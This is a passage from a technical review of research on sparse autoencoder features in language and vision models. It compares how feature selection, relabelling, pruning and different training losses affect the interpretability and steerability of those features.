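The filter can also reject a feature that works. Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens for the Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and nothing about Paris or towers, but steering with the feature makes Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower. The feature's output score would probably be close to zero, because the score depends only on the listed tokens.

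Liu and colleagues, who built the agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, account for lost concepts when comparing filters. They rank the 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with each filter, keep the best-ranked fraction, and plot the average steering score against the fraction kept. With a good filter, the average score rises as the fraction shrinks. They use the same steered texts and ratings for every filter.

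Without filtering, the features averaged 0.140. Over the whole curve, a filter that used the agent's descriptions did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than filtering by output score. Filtering by output score was therefore about 6% worse than not filtering. Liu and colleagues don't take this as a refutation, since their model was smaller and they followed AxBench's protocol for the judge, the instructions and the choice of steering factor. The way the factor is chosen matters a good deal, since on the same texts Arad and colleagues' rule gave an average of 0.105 instead of 0.140.

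In the agent-based filter, an LLM judge uses the agent's findings to estimate whether a feature will steer towards the concept it is named after. This in effect selects features whose names match their effects. The filter also takes a lot of compute, about 760,000 language model tokens per feature, whereas an output score takes six seconds on one graphics card.

### Names taken from tagged posts

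Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the descriptions with users' tags, such as "baseball", from posts on 11 Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from cooking to law. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The feature counts as detecting the topic if that share exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each pair of feature and tag, somewhere between 5% and 95%. They then scored every pair:

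$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature detects, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of posts it detects that don't have the tag. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten misses. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and features with an output score of at least 0.001, then took the 50 best pairs from each site.

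They steered Gemma 2 9B in layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature, with a strength chosen separately for each pair. On several sites, the average steering score roughly matched AxBench's score for LoRA, which is three to four times its score for SAE features. When they turned up a feature tagged "alcohol" and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That scored 0 because it ignored the question.

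Random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench, so clamping and careful tuning can't account for most of the improvement. Removing the output-score filter reduced performance only slightly. The filter's threshold was only a hundredth of Arad and colleagues' strictest one, so this is weak evidence about strict filtering, but it does show that features chosen by their activations alone can steer well.

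The selected features also did better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia descriptions, so relabelling is only part of the explanation. Features that closely match a topic seem to steer well, although they may have had better descriptions to begin with. SAEs with many active features per token did about as well as the sparsest ones, which had an L0 of around 10. This goes against the suggestion from Wang and colleagues' comparison that interpretability is a guide to steering only in sparse SAEs.

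AxBench had tried something similar, picking the feature that best detected each concept, but steering did not improve. The results may differ partly because the two papers defined detection differently. AxBench used a feature's highest activation in a text, so one word could be enough, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's features had to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens. The 5% threshold favours features that follow a topic through a text, which is close to what AxBench requires of a steered answer.

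The other reason is again that concepts are lost in the selection. AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches per site. If match scores follow a bell curve, the top 50 features in an SAE with about 131,000 are on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the correlation between matching and steering were 0.3, we'd expect those 50 to steer about one standard deviation better than average. The result is compatible with the weak correlations in the surveys.

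So bad labels and badly matched pairs of feature and concept caused part of SAEs' poor results in AxBench. It is hard to tell how much, because the tags cover popular topics with simple names, and prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but its reference score comes from AxBench's concepts and layers. Prompting stayed ahead throughout, mostly on fluency and following the instruction, since the concept ratings were nearly equal. The same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than in products.

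### Many features for one behaviour

To change a behaviour such as toxicity, researchers often steer with a hundred or more features at once. They collect examples of the behaviour and its opposite, and score each feature by how differently it activates on the two sets. They then add up the decoder directions of the highest-scoring features, weighting each direction by its feature's average activation.

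A strong statistical association doesn't guarantee that steering will have an effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient of association with the measured effect of steering. Among directions with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting. An attribution score, which estimates how the output responds to a change in the feature, had the right sign in all 380 cases.

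Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined four association rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Adding more features raised the success rate at first, but then it levelled off or fell. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100, though with 32 random draws we'd expect a few to do so by chance.

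Their explanation is that an SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, some of which rank low despite being useful. Their method works down the ranking, and each time it takes a feature, it also takes that feature's nearest neighbours, judged by the cosine between decoder directions. It stops when it has as many features as the original rule would have used. A neighbour $i$ gets a reduced weight:

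$$\bar z_i' = \bar z_i \cdot \max_{j \in \text{core}} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the neighbour's original weight, and the core is the set of features taken for their rank.

The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and association rule, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points (1.4 on average), and fluency hardly changed. On Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved. The benefit is consistent but small, and some of it may come from tuning the number of neighbours separately for each task.

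The descriptions of the selected features don't fit the explanation very well. For reducing toxicity in Gemma, the top five under one rule include features for vulgar expressions and anger, but also for medical test results and creativity in art and design. The anger feature's neighbours have sensible descriptions, such as profanity, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. The closest neighbours in the published examples have cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.54, but their descriptions are unrelated, such as differing values in relationships and women's health at work. Either many of these descriptions are wrong, or features with similar directions often have different meanings.

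Khan and colleagues' crowding measures use the same geometry to rank single features before any steering. When one feature needs a weak push and another needs a strong push, the measures identify the one that is easier to steer 61% to 82% of the time, but they don't predict what either feature will do.

### When a better name helps

Renaming a feature helps when it steers well but its label doesn't describe its effect. Liu and colleagues' agent found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on "progress" and related words, and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" when turned up. Someone looking for a British English feature wouldn't find it under the name "progress", but naming it after its effect would fix that without changing the SAE.

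Better naming can't help if the user needs one particular concept and the SAE's feature for it has no useful effect. For example, the layer 22 feature for unknown names didn't make Gemma refuse. A better name also can't correct the judge's scoring errors. When Jørgensen and Hansen's "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, the judge gave the result 0 for the concept.

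If a rule selects features for their effect without checking what that effect is, the user no longer has a description of what the features do. Wang and colleagues' token-confidence rule works this way, and a sum of a hundred features has no single description. This may not matter to someone reducing toxicity, who can measure the result directly, but it matters more to someone who chose an SAE to know what they were changing.

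A selection rule that rejects a feature also loses the concept unless it offers other features for that concept. For each concept on a fixed list, researchers could collect every feature whose description fits, steer with each, keep the best, and score the concept as zero if none works. The AxBench comparisons of single features don't do this. A concept often has several candidate features, and even the Eiffel Tower had 19 in seven layers of one model. Computing output scores for all 19 would take about two minutes, but the test would need to check the steered text for the tower, because it wouldn't appear among the logit lens tokens.

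## Training and pruning for one property or both

To find out whether making features more interpretable makes them less steerable, or vice versa, researchers have to change the SAE by deleting features, adding new ones or training with a different loss, and then measure both properties again. Applying a selection rule doesn't test this because it leaves the features unchanged.

### Pruning by one score or by both

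Kulkarni and colleagues started with the SAE for CLIP from their survey, where only 19% of features were above average on both interpretability and steerability. They added each feature's CLIP-Dissect interpretability score to its steering score and kept only the 30,000 features with the highest sums, out of 65,536. They then trained about 2,200 new features to make up for what the SAE had lost.

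To see what each score contributes, they repeated the procedure with features ranked by interpretability alone and by steerability alone.

| Ranking used for pruning | Interpretability | Monosemanticity | Steerability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.154 | 0.517 | 0.198 | 74.1% |
| Interpretability only | 0.233 | 0.566 | 0.216 | 73.4% |
| Steerability only | 0.167 | 0.520 | 0.288 | 71.0% |
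| Sum of both | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.261 | 73.8% |

The steering test sets one feature to a high value and all others to zero. ImageNet accuracy shows how well CLIP can still classify photographs from the rebuilt vectors, so it measures what the SAE preserves.

Pruning by either score alone misses most of the possible gain in the other. Ranking features by interpretability raised steerability by 0.018, a fifth of the 0.090 gained by ranking them by steerability. Ranking by steerability achieved about a sixth of the interpretability gain from ranking by interpretability. Neither ranking lowered the other property, though both would have if the two scores were strongly opposed. These figures suggest a positive correlation of at most 0.2, in line with the survey.

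Unexpectedly, ranking by the sum gave a higher interpretability score (0.244) than ranking by interpretability alone (0.233). The kept features can't explain this, because the 30,000 features with the highest interpretability scores must average at least as high as any other 30,000. Either the new features were less interpretable in the version ranked by interpretability alone, or the score used for pruning differed from the one used for evaluation. Kulkarni and colleagues don't discuss this result.

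They also judged the result with the same two scores they had used for pruning. Deleting the lowest scorers raises the average even though no remaining feature has changed. Some of the gain may also be luck, since a feature can get a high steering score from one lucky answer. The monosemanticity score was not used for pruning and still rose, which is some reassurance about interpretability, but there is no equally independent check on steerability.

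### Adding concepts that the SAE missed

The new features also add concepts that were missing. According to CLIP-Dissect, the original SAE had features for only 73% of a list of 4,729 ImageNet-related concepts and 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore assigned each new feature a concept from the ImageNet list that none of the kept features represented. They call the result a concept bottleneck SAE.

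The kept features stay frozen while the new ones train. Let $v$ be CLIP's activation, $b$ an offset, and $z'$ the activations of the kept features, with decoder $D'$. The new features have an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$:

$$c = E(v - b), \qquad \hat{v} = D'z' + b + D\,\sigma(c)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the five largest concept activations and sets the rest to zero. Training alternates between three losses:

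- The reconstruction loss brings $\hat{v}$ closer to $v$ and updates both $E$ and $D$.
- The interpretability loss updates only $E$. A separate, smaller CLIP model rates how well each image fits each concept, and the loss pushes $c$ towards those ratings.
- The steerability loss updates only $D$. It sends the rebuilt vector back through the encoder, giving $\hat{c} = E(\hat{v} - b)$, and pushes $\hat{c}$ towards the same ratings.

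The losses are split this way because interpretability scores depend only on the encoder. Steering replaces the encoder's output with values set by hand, so only the decoder affects what reaches the rest of the model. Kulkarni and colleagues also expected that updating the encoder with the steerability loss could harm interpretability, presumably because the encoder could lower that loss by adapting to the decoder's output instead of to images. With the split, the two losses never update the same weights.

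The steerability loss only trains the decoder to represent a concept in a form that the encoder can detect at the same layer. It does not involve LLaVA or any other model that uses CLIP's activations, so the same method works for several downstream models but can't correct a failure that arises later in one of them. Adding the loss raised steerability by only 2.9% and left interpretability about the same.

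| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added for named concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final SAE (kept and added) | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The kept features and the added features both score higher than the original SAE on interpretability and steerability. The only sign of a trade-off is between these two groups, where the added features are more interpretable than the kept ones but steer less well. This evidence is weak because Kulkarni and colleagues chose the kept features partly for their steering scores, while the added ones had to cover concepts that the SAE had failed to learn.

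The added features also had an advantage on interpretability, because they were trained on one CLIP model's ratings and CLIP-Dissect compares them with another CLIP model's ratings. But the final SAE still scored higher than the original SAE when Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five image-text models from outside the original CLIP family.

The added features make up only 7% of the final SAE, so most of the improvement in the averages comes from deleting features. In a separate experiment, a supervised autoencoder with only named concepts and no SAE features scored 0.308 on interpretability and 0.238 on steerability, again better than the original SAE on both.

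The steering gains were much smaller in other models. With LLaVA on the DINOv2 encoder, steerability rose from 0.179 to 0.192, while interpretability rose from 0.194 to 0.291. Both averages also rose in UnCLIP, the only set-up in which the survey found a negative correlation between the two properties. Steerability went from 0.642 to 0.659 and interpretability from 0.058 to 0.092.

### One slot for each relation

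In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people until it could answer questions about six relations, such as a person's birth date, university or employer. Their SAE has 10,000 ordinary features and six slots, one for each relation. They first trained it on reconstruction alone, then added three losses. An alignment loss makes the slot for the relation in the question the most active of the six. An orthogonality loss penalises correlation between the slots and the ordinary features, so that information about a relation stays in its slot. A value loss trains each slot's activation to help a small extra network predict the answer.

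The slots are named in advance, so there is no description to score. Yang and colleagues instead measured interpretability as the share of questions for which the right slot was the most active. To test steering, they asked for a person's birth date, pushed the university slot, and counted a success only if GPT-2 named that person's university. The table gives results for layer 6, with each version steered at its own best strength.

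| Training | Right slot most active, on new question wordings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | 91% | 85% |
| Without the alignment loss | 17% | 5% |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 69% | 5% |
| Without the value loss | 17% | 72% |

With six slots, the chance rate is 17%. The paper's abstract gives a swap rate of 94.8%, but its error analysis reports 154 failures in 1,000 swaps, a success rate of 84.6%, which agrees with the 85% in the table.

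Without the orthogonality loss, the slots still detect their relations fairly well but hardly steer. Removing the value loss instead leaves detection no better than chance, while the slots still steer fairly well if the steering strength is 50 times that of the full version. Training can therefore produce either property without the other. The full set of losses produced both, and removing any one improved neither. Yang and colleagues did not score the ordinary features for interpretability, so those features may have become less interpretable.

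The gap between detecting a relation and steering with it returned in a second, harder task, where GPT-2 had to combine two of 20 relations, as in "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The right slot was always the most active at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.9% of the time, compared with up to 2.7% for an SAE without the extra losses. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to intervening at only one position in one layer, while the answer depends on attention to all the earlier tokens. A linear classifier that identified the relation almost perfectly steered less well than AlignSAE.

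They also tried 91 relations from a real database of facts. The right slot was the most active for 76% of unseen questions, far above chance, but they report no swap test at that scale.

### Penalising large weights

Both of these methods need a list of concepts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used no labels and added only one term to the loss:

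$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{\mathrm{enc}}\|^2 + \|W_{\mathrm{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

This L2 penalty grows with the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. Because every decoder direction has a fixed length of 1, the decoder's part is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. The main aim was to make SAEs with different random starting points learn the same features. The share of surviving features that matched across three such SAEs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

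The steering test used TopK SAEs with 40 active features per token, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. It compared 300 live features from an SAE with the penalty to 300 from one without it, steering with each feature on three prompts. An LLM judged whether steering brought the text closer to the feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, while the distribution of interpretability scores hardly changed. Taken at face value, these results show that the penalty improved steering without reducing interpretability.

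About 90% of the features died during training with the penalty, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Of the 300 sampled survivors, 115 received no valid description and were excluded from the comparison, while all 300 features from the unpenalised SAE received one. Someone searching for features by description could not use those 115. Counting them as failures gives 72 successes in 900 attempts with the penalty and 57 in 900 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Scaled up to the whole SAE, these success rates are equivalent to about 140 features that steer reliably with the penalty and about 1,040 without it, although many of the 1,040 may be near-duplicates.

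Jedryszek and Crook also report that the correlation between interpretability and steering success rose from 0.060 to 0.144, and suggest that the penalty brings a feature's meaning closer to its effect. A correlation of 0.144 means that interpretability accounts for only about 2% of the variation in steering success. The increase is also uncertain, because a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.12, even if we treat the three attempts with each feature as independent. Jedryszek and Crook found a clearer change (p = 0.027) in how steeply the success rate rises with the interpretability score, but that slope tends to get steeper whenever the overall success rate goes up.

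The remaining decoder directions were no closer to being at right angles than those in the unpenalised SAE, so Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement in steering to the removal of redundant features that would otherwise interfere. But deleting other features from the SAE can't change the effect of the vector added during steering. The penalty must instead help either by leaving a better selection of features or by making the remaining features learn different directions.

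An unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 features would help settle this. Jedryszek and Crook did not train one, but they suspect it would learn largely similar features. If so, the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and the penalty is just a way to find a suitable size. The CLIP results also suggest that a smaller dictionary helps, since steerability and interpretability both rose as Kulkarni and colleagues kept fewer of the original features. Pythia-70M is also a very small model, so it can't show whether a larger one would tolerate losing nine features in ten.

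### Training on the model's output

The usual SAE loss ignores what the language model does with the rebuilt vector. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed that. They replaced the activation with the rebuilt vector, let GPT-2 continue from it, and penalised the difference between the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ and the normal ones $y$:

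$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. This end-to-end loss has no term for reconstructing the activation, so the SAE can produce the right output but change how the later layers compute it. A second version therefore also penalises errors in those layers' activations. In layer 6, preserving GPT-2's predictions about equally well took 69 active features per token with an ordinary SAE, 28 with the end-to-end SAE and 37 with the second version.

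Training on the output did not make the second version's features harder to interpret. Braun and colleagues tested this by having an LLM predict the activations of about 200 features per SAE. At a similar L0, the second version's scores did not differ from those of ordinary SAEs. Among SAEs that preserved GPT-2's predictions equally well, the second version's SAEs scored higher by 0.08 in layer 2 and 0.10 in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10.

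They did not test steering, and their loss doesn't directly train for it. The loss compares outputs when all the features have their natural values, while steering pushes one feature well beyond its natural values.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss but changed which features can be active. Instead of the $k$ largest activations, as in a TopK SAE, their gradient SAE keeps the $k$ features with the largest values of

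$$f_i(x)\left(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}|\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model's prediction error and $\beta$ is a large constant. The dot product estimates how much a small change along the feature's decoder direction would alter that error. A weakly active feature that matters to the prediction can therefore displace a stronger one that doesn't.

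In layer 7 of GPT-2, steering with features from the gradient SAE raised the probability of the tokens their decoder directions point to by over five times as much, on average, as steering with features from the other SAE. The gradient SAE's average was higher because it had fewer features with no effect. The most effective features of the two SAEs were about equally strong.

Three people judged 384 features without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated features from gradient and TopK SAEs about equally interpretable, and end-to-end features slightly lower. With only about 128 features from each type of SAE, they could have missed a small difference between gradient and TopK SAEs.

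This is the best evidence that a training method can improve single-feature steering without reducing interpretability, but the steering test covers only the tokens that the logit lens gives for each feature. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may not carry over to more abstract concepts. The method also has the awkward side effect that whether a feature is active depends partly on a token GPT-2 has not yet processed, because the prediction error depends on the actual next token.

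Later work made end-to-end training look less promising for control. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that ordinary training followed by a short final stage on both reconstruction and output (25 million of 500 million tokens) usually preserved the model's predictions as well as full end-to-end training did. The final stage had mixed effects on SAEBench scores, with RAVEL, the causal editing test, improving for ReLU SAEs and getting worse for TopK SAEs. Karvonen does not specifically mention a change in the suite's interpretability score.

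SAEs trained end to end throughout scored notably lower than ordinary ones on RAVEL and on several tests of how well features separate concepts. An SAE that preserves a model's predictions well can therefore still be a poor tool for changing one fact at a time. Karvonen suspects that the training data caused the lower scores, because end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, while ordinary training can shuffle activations from many texts. However, the ordinary SAEs in this comparison had seen the same text in the same order. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be truer to the model's computation but more entangled, and therefore harder to interpret.
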